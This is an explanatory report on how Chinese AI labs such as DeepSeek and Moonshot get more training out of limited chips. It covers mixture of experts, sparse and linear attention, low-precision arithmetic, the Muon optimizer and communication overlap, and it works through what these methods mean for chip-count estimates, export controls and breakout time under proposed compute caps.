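# Compute efficiency of Chinese AI labs and what it means for chip-based limits

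## What chip counts measure and what breakout time means

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest AI models need so much compute that companies train them on thousands of specialised chips at once. American firms hold most of those chips. Chinese firms, which have worked under US export controls since 2022, have far fewer, yet Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team have released models that come close to the best American ones. Analysts therefore disagree about how much can be learned from counting chips. This matters for export controls, and even more for proposals that states agree to limit AI compute and check compliance by counting one another's chips.

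Suppose country A has ten million AI chips and country B has one million, and each uses a tenth of its chips to train the same model. With the same methods, A finishes in 30 days and B in 300. If B's engineers then find a way to train the model with a quarter of the compute, B needs 75 days. B still has a tenth as many chips as A, but its training run takes only two and a half times as long and finishes 45 days later if both start together. If A adopts the same method, it needs 7.5 days, and B's run again takes ten times as long as A's.

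The companies are in roughly this position. In 2025 the American lab Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development and produces much of the data on chips.

### From chips to compute

The amount of compute a set of chips provides is the product of four numbers: how many chips there are, the peak speed of each, the share of that peak they reach in practice, and how long they run. The usual yardstick is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Its peak is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in training. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the chip reached 70 to 75% of this peak in tests of matrix multiplication,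 which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI training. A real training run can reach a much lower share, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Take 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of peak:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 70% of peak, the same chips would do about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a team with better software can get 75% more compute from the same number of chips.

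Countries own different kinds of chips, so analysts convert them into H100 equivalents, or multiples of one H100. Chris McGuire, a former US official, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power is the quality of the chips times their quantity. Nvidia's B200, at 2,250 trillion operations per second, equals about 2.3 H100s. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese chip of mid-2025, equals about 0.76 on paper, but Blablová and Rahman note that DeepSeek's engineers measured it at about 60% of an H100's performance. Analysts could therefore count a million of these Huawei chips as 760,000 H100 equivalents or as 600,000, depending on which figure they use.

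The conversion also depends on what the chips are used for. Pre-training, the first stage and usually the largest, teaches a model to predict text and other data and gives it its basic abilities. Post-training then shapes the model for particular tasks. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and software adjusts it according to a score. Inference means running the finished model, for customers or for the lab's own researchers. Labs also run many experiments, which take up most of their compute spending, according to Epoch AI. The same chips can serve any of these purposes, though some chips suit one purpose much better than another.

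Peak speed can be a poor measure of a chip's capacity for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with a long history of text held in memory. Memory size and the speed of links between chips matter a lot for this work. By this index one GB300, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, has eight times the capacity of an older H200, though its lead in peak speed is much smaller, according to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index models ideal conditions. When Epoch checked it against a real system, Moonshot's Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

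### How many chips each country has

A chip stock is the AI chips that a country or a lab can use. Epoch AI produced the newest estimate of national shares in October 2026, from customs records and data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Counting chips would overstate China's share of compute, because it received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, as its chips were weaker on average. The American share of each year's new compute rose from 60 to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data reported in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

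Absolute numbers are harder to pin down. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of a world total of 20 million. Later in 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's supply at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. The two estimates don't give a growth rate, because they come from different models and the higher one lies within the range of the lower. Both are small next to American holdings. Google alone had around 5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped another 2 million, by Epoch AI's count.

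Epoch's shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. The Institute for Progress estimates a ratio of roughly 16 to one for AI training compute, which is a narrower category than all AI chips. Saying that China has a tenth of US compute is a reasonable approximation between the two estimates, but only a rough one.

Much of the uncertainty comes from chips that never appear in Chinese sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total compute. Chinese firms also rent chips in foreign data centres, above all in Malaysia. Counts based on customs records assign these chips to the country where they land, whereas the ChinaTalk and Institute for Progress totals include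 them in Chinese supply. In April ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of Chinese compute. By November, using a new model, it had cut the share to about a fifth, while its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented clusters supply a third of what China can use for training the most advanced models, some 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The article calls these numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

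Other methods also have weaknesses. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States about 75% and China 15% of the performance in its dataset. ChinaTalk also tried working backwards from demand, estimating how much AI work China does and how many chips that would take. The result depends on the share of installed chips in use at any moment, which ChinaTalk assumes is 10 to 30%. Each percentage point changes the result by roughly 186,000 H100 equivalents.

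American export controls explain a good part of the gap and some of its unusual pattern. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on processing power and on the speed of links between chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market. The A800 had slower links but the same processing power, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The government blocked both chips a year later, and Nvidia turned to a weaker one, the H20. The government froze H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume that July. Since January 2026 it has also considered applications to sell the H200, which the Institute for Progress rates at almost six times the H20. It takes 25% of these sales and still bars the Blackwell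 generation, as Mahadik reports in *The Indian Express*. The Chinese government has in effect blocked H200 imports to push firms towards domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A US rule of November 2026 also covers chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### Compute caps and breakout time

Export controls are one government's policy towards its rivals, whereas a compute cap would be an agreed limit that binds the parties to it. A cap could limit the compute of a single training run, for example to a set number of FLOP, or the chips a country may hold or run. No international agreement of either kind is in force.

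Breakout time is the time a state would need, after abandoning an agreement, to build an AI system that the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the number of Iran's centrifuges largely to stretch that time to about a year, so that other governments could notice and respond. The simplest way to estimate breakout time for AI is to divide the compute that the forbidden system requires by the compute that the state's chips can deliver per day. By this estimate, halving a state's chips doubles its breakout time.

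Analysts have good practical reasons to base the comparison on chips. Chips are physical objects, which governments can seize or trace through customs. Training the largest models takes thousands of them in one place, with a matching supply of electricity. Very few firms can make them, and Blablová and Rahman point out that the Dutch company ASML is almost the only maker of the advanced lithography machines that print the circuits. Production outside these supply lines is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of individual sites. Epoch's researchers put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training method, by contrast, can exist as a few pages of notes or in the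 memory of the people who devised it. The smuggling estimates show that chip counts have gaps too, but officials can at least count chips in principle.

The objection is that chip counts leave out algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets per FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods or data reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a stated reference method. In the example above, Country B has a tenth of A's physical compute but, because of its fourfold saving, four-tenths of A's effective compute. A claim such as "four times as efficient" is meaningful only if it specifies the reference method and the task.

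This objection became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which was broadly comparable to leading American models from a few months earlier but built with fewer resources. According to CSIS, many commentators in both countries concluded that the controls had failed and that strong AI did not need huge numbers of the best chips. On the surface, figures from late 2026 give that view some support. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, while the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

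If the objection holds, an estimate based on chips alone overstates breakout time for whichever state has the better methods, and equal ceilings on chips do not give equal capability. The comparison would also go out of date as methods improve. CSIS cites an Epoch estimate that better algorithms and model designs have been roughly tripling what a given amount of compute can achieve each year. At that pace, a state that bought no more chips after signing an agreement could, two years later, do with its existing chips what would have taken nine times as many when it signed.

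## How Chinese labs get more training out of each chip

A training run feeds a model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token better. A simple formula gives the time this takes:

training time = (tokens × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak reached)

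A lab that can't buy more or faster chips can still reduce the compute that training requires and get more out of the chips it has. Mixture of experts and more efficient attention lower the FLOP per token, and a better optimizer or better connections between a model's layers reduce the compute needed to reach a given quality. Chips calculate faster with lower-precision numbers, and software that moves data between them while they calculate brings them closer to their peak speed. Chinese labs have published work on all of these methods, often in great detail, though most of the measurements come from the labs themselves.

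Many of the advertised efficiency gains apply to inference, so they do not shorten pre-training. They can shorten reinforcement learning, because the model uses inference to generate the attempts that software then scores.

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. The total number of parameters limits how much the model can store, but the compute needed per token depends mostly on the active parameters, the ones that token uses.

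DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

All parameters active: 6 × 1.6 × 10¹² ≈ 9.6 × 10¹² FLOP per token

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

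The second number is 33 times smaller, but DeepSeek's saving was less than 33-fold, because a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would probably be much better than V4-Pro. The fair comparison is with a dense model of equal quality, which would have between 49 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team claimed that its new base model, Qwen3-Next, did better on benchmarks than the team's dense model Qwen3-32B with 9.3% of the training compute. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion. Part of the saving came from using less data, since the team trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens it had collected for the Qwen3 series. If Qwen3-32B was trained on all 36 trillion, the shorter run would account for a factor of 2.4 and lower compute per token for about 4.5. Active parameters fell by a factor of ten, so the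 team would have achieved less than half of the theoretical saving per token.

The team also compared Qwen3-Next with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier MoE model with about as many active parameters, and found a saving in GPU hours of only a little over 20%. A cut in tokens of the size described above would be more than enough to explain that saving. Most of the tenfold figure therefore comes from the switch from a dense model to an MoE model and from the smaller dataset, and little of it can come from the other changes in Qwen3-Next's design.

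Moonshot's K2 model has 384 experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, but both models activate eight for each token. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, Moonshot's engineers found that a larger pool of experts consistently lowered the loss, a measure of prediction error, for the same amount of compute (FLOP). The newest models activate about 3 to 5% of their parameters.

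| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, activates 16 of its 896 experts, or 1.8%, for each token, according to its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026). Its share of active parameters is twice as high because some parts, such as the attention layers, process every token.

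These designs reduce arithmetic but need more memory and communication. The chips must hold every parameter, whether or not a given token uses it. At one byte each, V4-Pro's parameters would fill 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s, not counting the working data that training requires. Experts also sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. The load can also be very uneven. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter analysis, explains that a few experts tend to score highest for most tokens, so they learn the most and score highest even more often, while others receive no tokens and stop learning. The other chips then have to wait for the busiest one.

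DeepSeek-V3 balanced the load across its experts by raising or lowering an expert's score by a fixed amount after each step, depending on whether it had received too few or too many tokens. With nearly 900 experts, a fixed adjustment either overshoots or corrects too slowly. For K3, Moonshot instead calculates each expert's correction from the distribution of scores in the last batch. It also sends experts 3,584 numbers per token instead of 7,168. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* points out that this halves the size of each transfer, so the same links can serve more experts.

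### Attention that looks at less

Attention is the part of a model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the work. The model also stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. For long texts, this KV cache can take up more memory than anything else.

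DeepSeek first addressed this problem with latent attention, which it introduced in its V2 model in 2024. The model stores one compressed list of numbers for each token in each layer and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed, rather than storing them separately for every attention head. Moonshot uses the same method in K3. By the newsletter's calculation, ordinary attention with K3's dimensions would store 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, while latent attention stores 1,152, about 42 times less. The model still has to compare each token with all earlier ones.

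The V4 models also reduce the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. In Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), the model merges the keys and values of each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry. A lightweight scoring step then picks the entries that matter most for the current token, and the model runs full attention on only those. Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges much larger groups and skips the selection, since few entries remain. V4 alternates between the two methods. Compression loses detail in recent text, which usually matters most, so each token also attends to an uncompressed window of the latest tokens.

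With a context (total text length) of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP to produce a token as its predecessor V3.2, and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. Both figures are for inference at the extreme end of the range of context lengths.

Later in 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with a new version of the method, CSA2. It lets some layers reuse the cache that an earlier layer built, and sometimes also that layer's choice of entries. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), this and 4-bit storage cut the main cache to about a quarter of the size of V4-Flash's. Going from 4,000 to one million tokens of context raises the work per new token by only a quarter. The model also splits its layers into two halves and runs mostly the lower half while it reads a prompt, so it activates 8 billion parameters for reading and 16 billion for writing. Pre-training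 gains much less from this split because the model has to predict every token it reads, which requires both halves.

These methods save less compute in pre-training than they do at a million tokens, because most pre-training sequences are far shorter and attention is a smaller part of the work at short lengths. Moonshot started K3 on sequences of 8,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash's sparse attention from the start at 64,000 tokens, without first training a dense version, so it got some of the saving during pre-training, but it has not given a separate figure for that part.

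DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. By the six-FLOP rule, the smaller model took (16 × 45) ÷ (49 × 33), or about 45%, of the larger one's pre-training compute. This estimate is rough because the rule ignores differences in attention and V4.1-Flash also trained on images. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the design, so the 45% reflects everything that changed between the two models. Its engineers also acknowledge that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which smaller models have less room to store.

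### Linear attention at Moonshot and MiniMax

Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) does away with the growing cache in most layers. Each attention head keeps a single grid of 128 by 128 numbers, S, which stays the same size however long the text gets. For each new token, with key k and value v, the model does the following:

1. It fades S. Each of the 128 rows fades at its own rate, which depends on the token.
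2. It looks up the value that the faded S returns for k, which we can call v′.
3. It adds a share β of the difference between v and v′ to S, at the position that k indicates.

If S′ is the faded grid, the new grid is S′ + β·k(v − v′)ᵀ. Fading makes room for new text, and writing only the difference keeps entries for similar keys from accumulating on top of each other. The work per token is constant, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. These methods are therefore called linear attention.

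The drawback is that a fixed-size grid cannot return an exact word from far back, because keys have to overlap once a text is longer than 128 tokens. Moonshot therefore keeps latent attention in every fourth layer and in the last one. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 24 such layers among K3's 93, based on the model's published configuration. Those 24 layers still add to the cache with every token, so the memory saving can't exceed 93 ÷ 24, or about 3.9 times. The newsletter calculates that for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than it would with latent attention throughout.

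Moonshot also had to make the method suit its chips. An H100 reaches its 989 trillion operations per second only on units built to multiply large grids of numbers, while its general-purpose units reach about 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers. The fast units can't be used to update S one token at a time. The engineers rearranged the calculation to handle 16 tokens at once, and changed the fading rule so that intermediate numbers stay small enough for 16-bit arithmetic. Without these changes, the method could have taken more chip time despite needing fewer FLOP.

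Some outside groups have tested KDA. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares it, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet, the similar method in Qwen3-Next, which fades the whole grid at one rate. KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and improved mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that both KDA and their own variant of it beat standard Transformers, which use full attention. They also proved that the standard version of KDA cannot represent a rotation, the natural way for a layer to track something that cycles, such as the hour on a clock. Their variant can, and it keeps 96 to 97% of the speed, but it did no better than ordinary KDA at modelling language.

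MiniMax's experience suggests caution about tests at this size. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, and MiniMax claimed that M1 needed about a quarter of the FLOP of DeepSeek's R1 to generate a million tokens. In October 2025, MiniMax released M2 with full attention in every layer. Its engineers said that the hybrid design had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, and that its weaknesses in multi-step reasoning had appeared only at larger scale. They also found the software for linear attention much less mature, which could cancel out its theoretical savings in practice. They did not rule out returning to linear attention as texts grew longer and chips scarcer.

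K3 provides better evidence that linear attention can work in a very large model than the small tests do. Moonshot first tried its mix of layers in a 48-billion-parameter model in 2025, then used the same pattern in K3, which is 58 times as large. K3 keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers, twice the share in M1, which may partly explain why it avoided M1's trouble. Several other developers have since adopted KDA, including Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai).

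### Shorter numbers

Computers can store a number in 16 bits, 8 bits or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take less memory, travel between chips faster and usually allow more operations per second. The H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it works on 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic in late 2024.

An 8-bit operation takes about half the chip time of a 16-bit one, but a plain FLOP count doesn't reflect the difference. To account for this when comparing their own models, DeepSeek's engineers count each 16-bit operation in V4.1-Flash as 1, each 8-bit operation as 0.5 and each 4-bit operation as 0.25. A compute cap that didn't specify a number format would also fail to account for the difference.

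Going from 8 to 4 bits has saved less in training so far. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in 4 bits, which halves the memory they need, but current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. DeepSeek also used 4-bit training only after pre-training. Moonshot did the same with K3, starting at fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. The savings therefore come in reinforcement learning and in serving customers.

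Low precision fails when small rounding errors add up. The chips training V4 send each other corrections for the experts in 16 bits, which halves the traffic. Each chip then uses 32 bits to add up the corrections it receives, because the engineers found that low-precision sums accumulate errors. DeepSeek reports "marginal" losses from storing V4.1-Flash's cache in 4 bits.

### A better optimizer

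After each batch of text, the training software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. For years most labs used AdamW, which adjusts the size of the update for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, adjusts the update for each grid of parameters as a whole.

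A gradient matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others. It can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds their strengths. Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, so every direction has the same strength and the model also learns along the weak ones. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication. DeepSeek uses ten rounds in V4. The first eight quickly bring the strengths close to one, and the last two settle them there.

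Moonshot estimated in early 2025 that the Muon optimizer reaches a given loss with about half the FLOP that AdamW needs. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on that model, cites these experiments as showing that Muon does much better than AdamW with the same compute and model size, and therefore the same amount of data. Muon saves compute only in training, since a finished model runs without an optimizer. The saving is one of the largest that any of the labs report for a single change, but in K2's case the evidence comes from the lab that had already chosen the method.

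Muon caused problems at scale. While developing K2, Moonshot's engineers found that attention scores could grow until training became unstable, so they added a rule, MuonClip, that shrinks the relevant parameters when the scores get too large. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. DeepSeek solved the same problem in V4 by rescaling the numbers that go into the scores. Muon also needs each grid of gradients in one piece, whereas standard training software splits it across chips to save memory, so DeepSeek had to redesign how the grids are divided. For the parts of V4 outside the experts, the new arrangement typically wastes less than 10% of the memory involved, and when enough chips are used, some of them repeat the same optimizer calculation.

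### Connections between layers

In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total to the next layer. Engineers call this a residual connection. Training very deep models hardly works without it, but by the last layers, the contributions of the first ones are hard to pick out of the sum.

An earlier method, Hyper-Connections, keeps several running totals and learns how to mix them at each layer. DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became numerically unstable when they stacked many such layers, because the mixing can enlarge a signal at every layer. A signal that grows 5% per layer is about 130 times larger after 100 layers. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and each row and column of them to add up to one, so the mixing cannot enlarge the signal, however many layers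 there are. mHC needs more memory and more traffic between chips, which DeepSeek's engineers reduced until the delay was 6.7% of a stage of the training pipeline.

In Moonshot's Attention Residuals, each layer scores the outputs of earlier parts of the model and takes a weighted mix of them as input. K3 has 93 layers, and connecting each one to every earlier layer would create too much traffic between chips. Moonshot therefore groups the layers into blocks of 12, so that each layer draws on at most nine sources, one of which is the model's input. Moonshot reported that Attention Residuals raised training efficiency by about 25%.

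Neither method reduces the FLOP per token. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka divides K3's main changes into more efficient replacements for existing parts and this one addition, which lowers the loss. The 25% therefore means that the older design would need 25% more compute to reach the same loss. This gain is valuable to a lab with few chips, but it depends on how well the older design was tuned and on whether a lower loss carries over to useful abilities.

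### Hiding the cost of slow links

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, a chip has to send each token's data to the right experts, run the experts and send the results back. If it does these steps one after another, its compute units sit idle during the transfers. The problem is worst on chips with slow links, such as Nvidia's A800.

For V4, DeepSeek splits a layer's experts into small groups called waves. While the chip calculates one wave, it receives the data for the next and sends off the results of the last. DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.50 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, compared with a strong baseline without this overlap. Where quick replies matter most, such as when a model generates attempts for reinforcement learning, the speed-up was as high as 1.96 times. If all of the ordinary gain came from transferring data during calculation,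 transfers had previously added a third to two-fifths of the running time. DeepSeek did not report a figure for pre-training, so these results give little indication of how much faster V4's main training run went.

Overlap works only as long as the transfers take less time than the calculation. In V4-Pro, each token takes 6hd FLOP per expert, where h is the width of the model's data and d is the inner width of the expert, and needs 3h bytes of traffic. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 FLOP per byte, so a link of one gigabyte per second is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second. For a chip with the H100's 8-bit peak, roughly 2,000 trillion FLOP per second, the threshold is about 320 gigabytes per second. Below that, the calculating units sit idle while they wait for data. Above it, faster links would add almost nothing to this step, and the DeepSeek engineers advise chipmakers not to devote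 more of the chip to them.

With good enough programmers, a chip with slower links loses much less performance than its specifications suggest. A limit on link speed alone, like part of the 2022 US controls, is therefore easier to work around than a limit on processing power. But running calculation, memory and links all at once draws so much power that the chip slows down, which DeepSeek's engineers name as one of the main remaining obstacles.

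### What Kimi K3's 2.5 times means

Moonshot combined most of these methods in K3. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives their joint effect as "an approximately 2.5x improvement in overall scaling efficiency over Kimi K2". The number comes from scaling-law curves, according to a review by the newsletter ArXivIQ, also titled *Kimi K3*. Researchers typically draw such a curve by training models with increasing amounts of compute and plotting the loss each one reaches. If one recipe needs 2.5 times as much compute as another to reach the same loss, the second is 2.5 times as efficient. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes the gain as improvement in the model for a given amount of compute.

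Moonshot used its better recipe to build a much larger model, so K3's training compute was not 2.5 times lower than K2's. K3 activates 104.2 billion parameters per token and K2 activates 32.6 billion, so each token of K3's training took about 3.2 times as much compute.

The company itself measured the gain, against its own earlier model, and credits it to KDA, Attention Residuals, the sparser experts and "refined training and data recipes" together. If Attention Residuals contributed their 25% independently, the other changes together contributed a factor of two. Better data may account for a good part of that. It also makes the gain harder to measure, because the loss depends on the test text, and a change in training data can lower it more on some kinds of text than on others.

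Accounts differ on what the 2.5 figure covers. ArXivIQ describes it as a gain in pre-training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, another newsletter analysis, attributes part of it to the training side and lists software that balances experts across chips. That software would speed up a run without changing the loss at a given number of FLOP. The analysis also lists the millions of simulated computers that Moonshot used in reinforcement learning, which would not show up in a pre-training curve. If ArXivIQ is right, the gain from software that keeps chips busier would come on top of the 2.5, and the total gain per chip would be larger.

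Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so the 2.5-fold gain took a year. CSIS cites Epoch's estimate that algorithmic progress triples efficiency each year. The two figures come from different methods, and the gap between them is too small to mean much, so by Moonshot's own figure, its efficiency improved at about the same pace as the field as a whole.

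## How much compute and which chips the Chinese models used

Chinese labs usually publish two numbers that American labs keep secret: how many parameters a model activates for each token, and how many tokens it read during pre-training. With both, anyone can estimate the compute of the pre-training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula extends the earlier rule of thumb, six FLOP per active parameter for each token, to a whole run. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters and read 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

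6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI puts the same model at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so here the rule comes within a few percent.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
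| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

These runs are small relative to the chip stocks involved. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish pre-training V4-Pro, the largest run in the table, in about 28 days.

A model with few active parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Between V3 and V4-Flash, DeepSeek cut the active parameters by almost two-thirds but more than doubled the training tokens, so the estimated training compute fell by only a quarter.

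Kimi K3 is missing from the table because Moonshot does not appear to have published its token count. K3 activates 104.2 billion parameters, so each trillion training tokens took about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If K3 was trained on only as many tokens as K2, its pre-training took about as much compute as V4-Pro's. If it was trained on 45 trillion, as V4.1-Flash was, its pre-training took about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times as much.

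### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers one successful pass through the pre-training data and leaves out post-training and the work of comparing tokens in attention. Epoch AI estimates that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 0.6 × 10²⁴ more than V3. Its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, is 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40% more than the rule gives for K2's pre-training. Post-training presumably accounts for most of these differences.

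Repeated work isn't counted either. *DeepSeek-V4* reports sudden jumps in the loss while the V4 models were training, which DeepSeek's engineers traced to extreme values in the expert layers. When one occurred, their software went back to an earlier state of the model and continued for a while in a safer mode that took about 20% longer. The engineers call the total overhead negligible, but a lab with a less stable run could lose much more compute.

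The result is also a count of useful arithmetic, which is far less than the chips could do in the time a run takes. DeepSeek reported that V3's pre-training used 2.66 million hours of H800 time. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, those hours could have delivered 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the useful work was about 35% of the peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is 1,513 trillion operations per second, and the useful work was 23% of that peak. An inspector estimating training compute from chip hours would have to know which of these figures to use.

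### Estimates for American models

For closed American models, outsiders must estimate both the size and the amount of data, or work from what is known about the developer's data centres. Epoch AI labels each of its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It also scores each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI score |
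|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 125.8 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | confident | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.3 |
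| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.1 |

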